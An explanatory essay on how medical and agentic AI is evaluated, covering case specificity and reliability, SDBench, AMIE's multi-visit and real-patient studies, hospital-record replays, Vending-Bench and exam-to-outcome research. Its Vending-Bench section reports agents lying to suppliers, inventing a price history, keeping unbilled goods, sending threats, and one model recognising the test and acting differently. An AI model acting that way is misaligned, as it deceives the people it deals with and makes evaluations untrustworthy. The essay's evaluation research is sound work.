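Examiners in medicine also found that a doctor's performance on one case is a poor predictor of their performance on the next. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported this in their book *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), and educators now call it case specificity. For example, a doctor who is excellent at handling chest pain may be only average at handling a rash. Later studies typically found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between doctors' scores on two different cases.

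This determines how many cases an exam needs. Reliability is the correlation one would expect between the same candidates' scores on two comparable sets of cases. If single cases correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an exam with *n* cases as

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Examiners commonly want at least 0.8 for important decisions about individuals.

| Correlation between two cases | Reliability with 12 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 | Cases needed for 0.9 |
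|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 10 | 21 |

The problem is worst for practical exams with standardised patients, people trained to present the same case identically to every examinee. These exams can assess how a doctor talks to a patient and physically examines them, which no written case can. But each encounter takes about 15 minutes, and examiners have to train and pay the actors. The USMLE's clinical skills exam, which ended in 2021, used 12 encounters and took most of a day. If scores on any two cases correlate at 0.1, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 36 encounters, or nine hours. An exam that only has to fail the weakest candidates can use fewer encounters, because most candidates are far from the pass mark.

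Adding another patient usually helps more than having a second examiner watch the same encounter, because much of the variation in scores comes from the case. Likewise, running an AI agent repeatedly on a few cases should help less than adding cases, since repeated runs show how consistent the agent is with those patients but not how it would do with others.

### How many cases an AI test needs

The doctors' figures don't carry over directly to AI models, because reliability depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose that the models' true accuracies have an average of *p* and a standard deviation of *σ*, and that all cases are equally hard. Two single cases, each marked right or wrong, then correlate at

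*r* = *σ*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

For a mixed group of old and new models that average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, *r* is 0.09, about the same as for doctors, and around 40 cases are enough for a reliability of 0.8. For leading models that average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, restriction of range again lowers *r*, this time to 0.0025, and the same reliability takes about 1,600 cases.

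The estimate of 1,600 is somewhat too high for a real benchmark, because every model faces the same cases and some are hard for all of them. Only the cases where one system succeeds and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. If adding the panel changed whether GPT-5 succeeded on 20% of SDBench's 304 hard cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be 5 points, more than the panel's gain of 4.3. If it changed the result on only 10%, the margin would be 3.5 points and the gain would be statistically significant.

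A few hundred cases also leave small samples once researchers divide them by type. If SDBench's 304 cases were spread evenly over 15 specialties, each specialty would have about 20. For an agent that gets 80% of them right, the score in each specialty would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. SDBench can show that MAI-DxO did far better than the generalists overall, but not that the system is as good at neurology as at infections, and case specificity suggests it may not be.

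AI agents are easier to test repeatedly than doctors because they don't get tired and no actor has to play the same patient over and over. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the language model at about $0.15 per case, so 1,600 cases would cost $240. Good cases are scarce, as is physicians' time to check them. It would therefore make sense to spend money on new patient cases, including healthy patients, before adding more elaborate conversation to a small set.

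Hospital records can supply more cases. MIRA, an agent introduced in June 2026, worked in a simulated health-record system on 574 real emergency cases, enough to keep the standard error of an accuracy score to at most about 2 points. Working in record software also requires an agent to find relevant entries and place orders correctly, neither of which SDBench tests. But real records contain only the tests that doctors ordered. For other tests, simulation builders must either leave out results, which can give the agent clues, or invent them, in which case they can be too typical.

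The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What it measures | Main expense | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette with answer options | Medical knowledge and reasoning from selected facts | Writing and checking questions | The writer has already found the facts and listed the right answer |
| Case revealed in fixed stages | Revising a diagnosis | Expert answers for every stage | The next facts arrive even if the agent would never have asked for them |
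| Real record with tests on request | Choosing tests and using the results | Access to hospital data | Missing results show what the real doctors thought unnecessary |
| Simulated patient, as in AgentClinic | Taking a history | Case files and checks on the patient model | Scores can depend on turn limits and on which model plays the patient, and the patient may be too cooperative |
| Gatekeeper with invented results, as in SDBench | Questions, tests, stopping and cost together | Physicians to review the gatekeeper, judge and prices | Invented results may be too typical, and patients don't hide anything |
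| Simulated health-record system, as with MIRA | Finding information and acting through software | Building the software and preparing the records | A low score may reflect trouble with the software instead of poor diagnosis |
| Standardised patient | Consulting with a person | Training and paying actors | Too few cases, and healthy actors can't show most physical signs |
| Trial with members of the public, as in Oxford | What people tell a model and what they take from its reply | Recruiting and paying hundreds of participants | Participants may act out a scenario differently from a real illness |

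## Tests that follow a patient or task over weeks and months

Most of the medical tests described so far cover a single encounter, which ends when the agent gives a diagnosis, but illness often continues after that. The treatment may not work, or a new symptom may suggest a disease that the doctor dismissed a month ago. To notice either problem, she has to check whether the patient has improved, and her old notes will help only if they are accurate.

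A doctor can also test a diagnosis by waiting to see whether a symptom goes away. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of patients with a certain cough have lung cancer and the rest have an infection. After four weeks, the cough has gone in 90% of the patients with an infection but in only 10% of those with cancer. The cough is therefore nine times as likely to persist in a patient with cancer as in one with an infection, and if it does persist, the probability of cancer rises from 1% to about 8%. The only drawback of this test is a four-week delay for the patients who do have cancer. A benchmark limited to a single encounter can show whether an agent tells the patient to come back in four weeks, but not whether the agent remembers the reason for the visit when the patient returns.

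Longitudinal evaluations try to measure these skills by following one patient, project or business through repeated decisions over simulated or real weeks and months.

### AMIE over three visits

Google built a version of its medical research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to manage patients over several visits. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases from five specialties. Each case had three visits by text chat. The same trained actor played the patient once with AMIE and once with a doctor, without knowing which was which. In many cases the patient had several diseases or did not tell the whole truth.

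AMIE carries a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a plan of tests and treatments from one visit to the next. One part of the system talks to the patient. Another writes the plan by searching 627 clinical guidelines, reading about six of them in full, drafting four plans and merging them. The doctors could consult the same guidelines.

Ten specialists, who did not know whether AMIE or a doctor had seen the patient, rated each visit on 15 measures of the plan's quality. The table gives the percentage of favourable ratings on three of those measures, with AMIE's figure first.

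| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments precise enough | 94 / 67 | 90 / 70 | 91 / 70 |
| Tests precise enough | 91 / 91 | 99 / 84 | 100 / 88 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89 / 75 | 91 / 76 | 93 / 81 |

AMIE led on the plan as a whole by 88% to 74% at the first visit, but its lead was not significant at later visits. The doctors were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the second and third visits, but the margins could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports a highly significant lead for AMIE on follow-up advice at the first visit, 100% against 98%. A difference of two cases in 100 can't be significant, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

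These are good results for a system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and evidence against the idea that language models lose track of a case over several visits. Part of the lead comes from the study's scoring, which rewarded following British guidelines. The doctors worked in Canada and India and would not normally follow them.

A more serious limitation is that the script fixed the patient's symptoms, test results and response to treatment at the second and third visits, whatever AMIE or the doctor had done at the first. An agent that chose the wrong drug would meet much the same patient at the next visit as one that chose the right drug. The study shows that AMIE can adjust a plan to new findings, but not how well it copes with the effects of its own mistakes. The NBME's sequential item sets have the same weakness.

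The script also determined when the patient came back, so neither AMIE nor the doctors could really use time as a test. The visits were weeks or months apart in the story but only a day or two apart in reality. Palepu and colleagues think this helped the doctors because they had less time to forget. The specialists saw all three visits before rating any of them, so they could judge an early plan by how the case turned out, though this applied equally to AMIE and the doctors. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients, as the next section describes.

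### Successive hospital records

Real records already contain the course of an illness, so test designers don't have to invent one. The emergency cases that Mehandru and colleagues used to study belief updating belong to a larger collection, with 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients who made 3,984 emergency visits between March 2022 and March 2024. The collection also includes notes from each patient's previous hospital encounter. These notes carry information from one encounter to the next, but hospital staff wrote them, not the model.

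The model rates the urgency of the case on a five-level scale, names the final diagnosis and chooses what should happen to the patient next. A program compares each answer with the hospital's record. DeepSeek-R1 matched the recorded urgency in 61% of cases and the exact billing code for the diagnosis in 30%. The 30% figure understates the model's diagnostic accuracy because many codes differ only in detail, and the researchers also score a looser match on 530 broad categories.

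The collection tests whether a model can use a patient's history, which a vignette barely tests. It tests follow-up less well, because at least 84% of the patients have only one emergency visit in the collection, and an early mistake by the model doesn't change the notes it receives later.

A model can also match the record without making a good medical decision. The ten possible outcomes include leaving before being seen and leaving against medical advice, and a model that gets these right has only predicted what the patient did.

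### The test that the real doctor did not order

Replaying a record causes a deeper problem whenever the agent chooses a different action from the real doctor, because the record shows only what happened after the doctor's choice.

In a hypothetical example, 100 men have chest discomfort that does not come on with exertion. Based on the figures used earlier, about nine of them are having a heart attack. The real doctor diagnosed reflux in all 100 and sent them home, while the agent would order a troponin test for each man and keep those who test positive in hospital. The table uses the earlier losses of 50 for a missed heart attack, 5 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a test.

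| | Real doctor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed | 9 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 91 | 94 |
| Total loss | 450 | 125 |
| Decisions that match the record | 100 | 87 |

The agent is clearly better, but it scores 13 points lower on agreement with the record. Eight of the 13 cases counted as errors are the heart attacks it caught. If the benchmark also scores the choice of tests, the agent loses a mark for each of the 100 troponin orders.

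In practice, a replay would not get this far because the troponin results don't exist. If the program returns "not available", the agent has to decide without the result it requested. It may then send everyone home, which would match the record perfectly and score well on the benchmark despite missing nine heart attacks.

Later records can fill in some of what is missing. If a man diagnosed with reflux comes back two days later with a heart attack, his record shows that the first diagnosis was wrong. But if he goes to another hospital or dies at home, the data may still list him as a case of reflux.

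Statisticians can do more if other doctors did order the test for similar patients. If one in five of those patients had the test, they count each tested patient five times to represent the whole group. These weights multiply with each further choice. Suppose an agent makes five choices in a row, each of which doctors made for only one similar patient in five. Only 0.2<sup>5</sup> of the records, or one in 3,125, would follow the same path. The emergency collection would have about one such visit. Even 3.5 million patient records, the number Ren and colleagues give for training a medical model called EHR-R1, would contain only about 1,100.

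The method also assumes that the records show why some patients had the test and others didn't. A doctor may have ordered troponin because the man was grey and sweating, but not written that down. The tested men would then be sicker than the untested ones, and no weighting based on the records would correct for it.

### A simulated vending machine

A simulator avoids the missing outcome by calculating the result of each action the agent takes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a small business this way. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine at its location. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash.

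Sales follow a formula that gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales fall when the price rises. With an elasticity of 2, for example, charging 10% above the reference price lowers sales by about 20%. The day of the week, the weather and the range of products also affect sales.

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and has harsher conditions. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. An agent that can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Otherwise, the score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

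The table combines the November standings in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It leaves out some models.

| Model | Average balance after one year (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
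| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a static test, would not have predicted this order. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more of its factual questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but earned only a third as much. However, Carbon has the better net score on that test, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

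The best models now run the business profitably for a year, though perhaps not very well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times Carbon's result. That figure is an estimate rather than a person's actual result. The one person in the original study played for five hours and finished with a net worth of $844, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of $2,218.

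### How runs collapse

In the original study, every model had runs that failed, and the failures usually began with a delivery. The agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's email, but the goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have checked again that afternoon, but it often concluded that something had gone badly wrong and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

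Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. In that run, it declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily threats, ending with a legal notice that gave him one second to pay. o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

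These runs look much like premature closure. The agent treated one failed check as conclusive and never returned to the simpler explanation that the goods were late. Waiting and checking again would have been enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from one such failure when it reread an old email and noticed that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine.

Running out of memory does not explain the collapses. The agents could see only the most recent part of their history, about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), plus any notes they looked up. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after this memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one.

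Such collapses no longer separate the leading models. Andon Labs found that the best models stay equally active throughout the year and do well largely because they get good prices, by negotiating or finding better suppliers.

Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly for a newer reason. According to 新智元, it recognised the test and recalled details of the sales formula from the original paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution. Still, an agent that suspects every supplier of being part of a test may behave differently in a real business.

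The bank balance also doesn't show how an agent earned the money. Andon Labs read the records of its September runs and found that Claude Opus 5.5 had invented a price history for a new supplier by multiplying the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for, whereas GPT-6 Astra earned slightly more without lying.

### Late feedback, early luck and the price of a run

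The effects of a poor choice of supplier in February may not be clear until the summer, after the agent has made hundreds of other decisions. This delay makes it hard for the agent to learn from the mistake and for researchers to find it. *AutoVend* (2026) says more generally that final outcomes show little about why agents succeed or fail, and describes newer business tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

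An early choice can also outweigh everything that follows. Two equally skilled agents might each earn $20 a day with an ordinary supplier and $40 with a cheap one. If one happens to find the cheap supplier on day 10 and the other on day 100, the first finishes $1,800 ahead, nearly twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Each run provides only one observation for comparing final balances, even if it contains 5,000 messages.

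Researchers could average out the luck with more runs, but runs are expensive. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If a model's balance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $2,000, estimating the difference between two models' average balances to within $1,000 (a 95% margin of error) takes 31 runs of each. The Astra runs alone would cost about $25,000.

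A simulated year passes quickly; each run in the original study took 5 to 10 hours. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up businesses and run them in the real world, so the test can't be sped up. In early December, eight of these businesses had made 11 sales in total, and all were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. It is too soon to tell whether the ideas are bad or the businesses are just new.

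Medical studies have the same problem with time, and models keep improving while researchers wait for results. Mehandru and colleagues note that o1-preview was already out of date when the study of its emergency diagnoses appeared. If the length of task that leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measure suggests, it grows tenfold during a one-year study. The results would still describe the old model accurately, but few people would be using it.

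### Branching cases, checkpoints and silent running

Test designers could make AMIE's scripted patients respond to treatment, as the vending machine's customers respond to prices, but writing a script by hand for every sequence of choices quickly becomes impractical. If the agent has three options at each visit, a three-visit case needs one version of the first visit, three of the second and nine of the third, or 13 scripts instead of three. A set of 100 cases would need 1,300 scripts, and a doctor should check each one.

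A simulator can instead calculate the patient's course from rules about the disease and its treatment. It can run the same patient once with the troponin test and once without, which allows a comparison that a replay can't provide. But the comparison is reliable only if the rules are accurate. If the rules make every infection clear up within four weeks, waiting four weeks will perfectly distinguish infection from cancer, and an agent that relies on waiting will score higher than it should. Such rules are easiest to justify for common diseases with well-measured responses to treatment.

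Checkpoints remove differences caused by early luck and make tests cheaper. Researchers save the complete state of a simulation, including the stock, money, unread emails and notes, and start every agent from there. Both agents in the supplier example would begin day 100 with the same suppliers, so any later difference would reflect what they did next. A 30-day stretch with GPT-6 Astra should cost about $67 instead of $810, so the same budget would pay for 12 times as many attempts. Researchers can also choose where to start, such as the morning of an expected delivery, to see within a few messages whether an agent waits and checks again.

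The weakness of starting from a checkpoint is that the agent inherits a situation it did not create. A careful agent might never have reached day 100 with so little cash, and a careless one avoids the effects of its own earlier mistakes. The agent also has to work from someone else's notes, so the test reveals little about the quality of its own. Researchers could take some checkpoints from the agent's own failed runs to see whether it can recover from the kind of trouble it gets into. Checkpoints work best alongside a few full runs, which show how often the agent gets into such trouble.

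Neither method involves real patients. A hospital can include them safely by running the system silently. The system receives each patient's information as it comes in and logs what it would do, but the clinicians don't see its advice. It can't have memorised the case, because the outcome hasn't happened yet when it logs its decision. The test also automatically includes healthy people and patients with harmless complaints, who are missing from SDBench's published cases.

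Silent running alone doesn't solve the problem of the missing outcome, because the doctor still decides which tests the patient gets. But researchers who plan ahead can collect information that an old record would lack. They can phone every patient after 30 days, and so find the man who had his heart attack at another hospital. With patients' consent, they could store a little blood from everyone and measure the troponin later, which would supply the results missing from the replay of the 100 men. They still could not learn what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment.

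A silent system also can't ask the patient anything. It works from the answers to the doctor's questions, so the study doesn't test how well it questions patients, which is the skill that most often accounts for the gap between a high vignette score and a low interactive one. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the system flags a heart attack in a man who is about to go home. If someone warns the doctor, that patient's outcome no longer shows what the doctor would have done alone, but if nobody does, the man may die a preventable death.

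## Whether scores predict results in practice

Running a system without showing doctors its advice can show what it would recommend, but not what doctors would do with the advice or whether their patients would be better off. Researchers have similarly studied for decades whether human doctors who do well on licensing exams go on to give better care, because the exams are worth holding only if they do.

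### Exam scores and patient deaths

The largest recent study is *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024). It linked the certification exam scores of 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after hospital inpatients, to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. About 3.5% of the patients died within seven days. The risk was 8.0% lower when the doctor had scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%), or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were also 9.3% lower.

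The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result doesn't just mean that high scorers get jobs at better hospitals. By 30 days, though, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, and readmissions no longer differed.

Supervisors also rated each doctor at the end of residency, after watching them work for years, but these ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died 2.7% more often, with an interval from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more. This suggests that observing real work is not necessarily more informative than a written exam. Supervisors may be reluctant to give low ratings, or may use the scale differently from one hospital to the next, while every candidate takes the same exam.

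A second study found a similar result for the shorter tests that certified doctors now take throughout their careers. The study covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays, according to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025). Almanac, a publication for people who run medical training, reports that seven-day mortality was again 8% lower among patients of the top-scoring quarter of doctors than among patients of the bottom quarter, and readmissions were 5% lower. ABIM runs both exams and employs the lead researcher, so it has an interest in the results.

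Older studies agree fairly well. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied foreign-trained doctors in the United States and found that their hospital patients were about 4% less likely to die for each additional standard deviation in the doctor's score on a USMLE exam. The averages of the top and bottom quarters of a normal distribution are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so Gray and colleagues' 8% is about 3% per standard deviation. In Canada, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) studied 3,424 doctors who had taken a clinical skills exam with standardised patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more complaints to medical regulators. British exam results also predict which doctors regulators will later sanction, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*.

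None of these studies can show that exam knowledge itself saves lives, because nobody can assign exam scores at random. This limitation may not matter to an exam board, which only needs the score to predict who will be a good doctor, but it matters to anyone who trains a doctor or an AI model specifically to raise the score.

The effects are also small compared with everything else that influences patient survival. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 5% of the variability in the likelihood of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Exam scores can account for only part of the 5% attributed to doctors.

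Better care doesn't always mean fewer deaths. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks. Board-certified doctors more often met standards such as giving aspirin, but their patients were no more likely to survive. A second study in the same review did find lower mortality among heart attack patients of certified doctors.

### What doctors can do and what they do

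A doctor who does well in an exam may do much less for an ordinary patient when busy. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, tested this by having the same doctors see the same four cases twice. Standardised patients, played by actors, first booked ordinary appointments with family doctors in the Dutch province of Limburg. Each had a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder or diabetes that needed a check-up. The doctors had agreed to such visits at least a year earlier, and none recognised a patient as an actor. Five months later, 34 of the doctors saw the four cases again at the medical school, played by different actors. This time they knew it was a test and had no time pressure.

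After each consultation, the actors recorded what the doctor had done. Dutch national standards determined which actions were necessary, optional or superfluous. The table gives averages across all four consultations.

| | In practice | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Optional actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
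| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did 49% more in the test than in practice, but about two fifths of the additional actions were superfluous. They still did 32% more of the necessary actions in the test. In practice, they did only 55% of what the standards required, although they showed in the test that they could do at least 72%.

More surprisingly, the test did not identify the doctors who did most in practice. The correlation between the two total scores was −0.04. It rose to 0.45 when the researchers used a different score, the share of a doctor's actions that were necessary divided by the time taken. They conclude that an exam can predict practice if it takes efficiency and time into account. But the time taken had a correlation of 0.49 by itself, while the share of necessary actions had almost none, so the combined score may mainly show that doctors who are quick on the test are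 also quick in practice.

The study is also small. With 34 doctors, a correlation of −0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.30, so a modest link could have gone undetected. The diabetes case was somewhat unfair to the doctors. They explained that they would normally gather information about a chronic disease over several appointments, but scoring a single visit treats anything left for later as an omission.

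This exam used standardised patients, the most realistic format that medical schools have, so it had none of the faults of a vignette. It still overstated what the doctors did in practice. Even in an interactive test, people behave differently from how they do when they think nobody is testing them.

Written cases can distort behaviour in a different way. In *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent actors posing as patients with a urinary tract infection to 48 family doctors, then gave the same doctors a written version two months later. Overall scores were similar, but the doctors took significantly more unnecessary actions on paper, where extra tests cost nothing and no other patients were waiting.

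In India the gap affects treatment as well as questions. *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India* (Manoj Mohanan and colleagues, 2015) compared how health workers in rural Bihar, most of whom had no medical degree, answered vignettes with how they treated actors who visited unannounced and described a sick child. Many workers who recommended rehydration salts in the vignette did not give them to the actor. The salts are cheap and easy to use, so a lack of knowledge was not the only thing holding the workers back.

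### How a weak correlation can matter

Gray and colleagues and Rethans and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. An exam can overstate how well every doctor performs in practice and still rank them correctly. That ranking is mostly what an exam board needs, but patients care about how well their doctor treats them.

The sizes of the two studies also explain a good deal. Gray and colleagues had about 66 hospital stays per doctor, so a typical doctor had only two or three patients who died within seven days. Chance alone would give the doctors' death rates a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, while each standard deviation of exam score accounts for a difference of about 0.11 points. The correlation between a doctor's exam score and observed death rate would therefore be about 0.05. Detecting such a correlation reliably takes about 3,000 doctors,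 so a study of 34 has almost no chance of detecting it.

If the link is causal, an exam that saves three lives per 1,000 hospital stays is well worth having, but a particular doctor's score barely helps predict how many of that doctor's patients will die this year.

Rethans and colleagues later proposed the Cambridge Model, in which a doctor's performance depends on competence, personal influences such as health and relationships, and the system the doctor works in, including its facilities and the time available. An exam measures competence and holds the other two factors fixed. The personal influences don't apply to AI models, but the system around them matters just as much. For example, a hospital may connect a model to incomplete records or show its advice only after the patient has gone home.

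### Why the link may not carry over to AI

A doctor who passes the certification exam has also spent years on hospital wards learning to take a history, notice when someone looks ill, and call a colleague when she needs help. The exam tests little of this directly, but people who learn the material well probably tend to learn these skills well too. Gray and colleagues found a small sign of this. Doctors in the top quarter of exam scores called in specialists 2.4% more often than those in the bottom quarter.

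Suppose that good care depends on exam knowledge *K* and on other skills *S*, with weights *b*<sub>K</sub> and *b*<sub>S</sub>. If *S* rises by *d* on average for each extra point of *K*, then someone who studies only exam scores will find that care improves by

*b*<sub>K</sub> + *b*<sub>S</sub>*d*

per point. With invented values of 0.2 for *b*<sub>K</sub>, 0.8 for *b*<sub>S</sub> and 0.5 for *d*, care improves by 0.6 per point, and two thirds of that comes from skills the exam never measured. If a developer then trains a model on exam questions and its other skills stay the same, care improves by only 0.2 per point. The link found in doctors would overstate the benefit threefold.

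For AI models, *d* need not be zero, since models that are much better at one kind of test are usually better at others. But it can be zero or even negative for a particular model. After extra medical training, Meditron3-8B did slightly better on complete cases but much worse when it had to ask the questions. A doctor with this weakness would have trouble getting through residency, because somebody would notice that she wasn't questioning her patients.

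The studies of doctors also cover only people who had finished medical training, so researchers can't use them to interpret a score of 97% from a system that has never examined a patient. They have to test AI in clinics to learn what that score means.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

An AI tool can prevent harm only if the clinician was about to make a mistake, the tool catches it, the clinician acts on the advice, and acting on it changes what happens to the patient. Even when all four happen, a trial with too few patients may miss the benefit. The best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi.

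Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor beside them. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes as the officer types them. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The officer can ignore it.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported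 events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If some clinics have more failures whatever the treatment, this imbalance can hide a benefit. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for any benefit depends on it.

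A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officer's decision about the advice to be justified in just 28.4% of cases. So at Penda, much more of the tool's potential benefit was lost because officers didn't fully follow its advice than because the advice was bad.

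But a review of alerts can't show how often the tool stayed green when it should have turned red. AI Consult also receives only what the officer has typed. If she didn't ask whether the pain comes on with exertion, the tool can't check the answer. In effect, she writes the vignette and GPT-4o answers it, so the model doesn't have to question the patient, the part of the work that models have done worst.

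In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, notes by officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. But the software let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. Officers' treatment of particular conditions changed much less. They prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 79% without it, and their treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition showed no detectable difference.

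Language models often match or beat clinicians on vignettes, so a forecast based on vignettes would have predicted a large benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, gave a better basis for forecasting this result. It found that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If every treatment failure at Penda came from one of these errors, failures would fall by about 15%, from 2.0% to 1.7%. Many patients come back for reasons unrelated to errors, so the real reduction would be smaller.

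The trial had enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Under the same statistical assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.7% would take about 95,000 patients, ten times as many as the trial had. The earlier study's forecast was therefore rather accurate, because it implied a benefit too small to detect in this trial. The results make it unlikely that failures were halved, but a 15% reduction is well within the trial's confidence interval.

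Deaths and hospital stays are rarer still. In the control group, 17 patients died or were hospitalized, compared with 14 in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events, and they decided not to extend theirs.

Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she says. This may be the most valuable thing the tool did that month, but it would hardly affect the results of a trial of this kind. An infant sent home with an undetected defect may seem fine to his parents 14 days later, and the trial would then count the visit as a success.

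Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15, which makes the model easier to justify even if its benefit is small. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### AMIE with real patients

AMIE had previously performed well with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Before an urgent appointment, each patient texted with AMIE, which asked about the problem and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

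One hundred patients completed the chat with AMIE, and 98 of them also saw the doctor. The supervising physicians added something three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. No chat met the criteria for stopping it, but with only 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 incidents in a health system with a million visits.

Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed each patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 56% of the patients, in its top three for 75% and in its top seven for 90%. These are good results for a system that could only chat, and they show that AMIE can cope with real patients as well as actors following a script.

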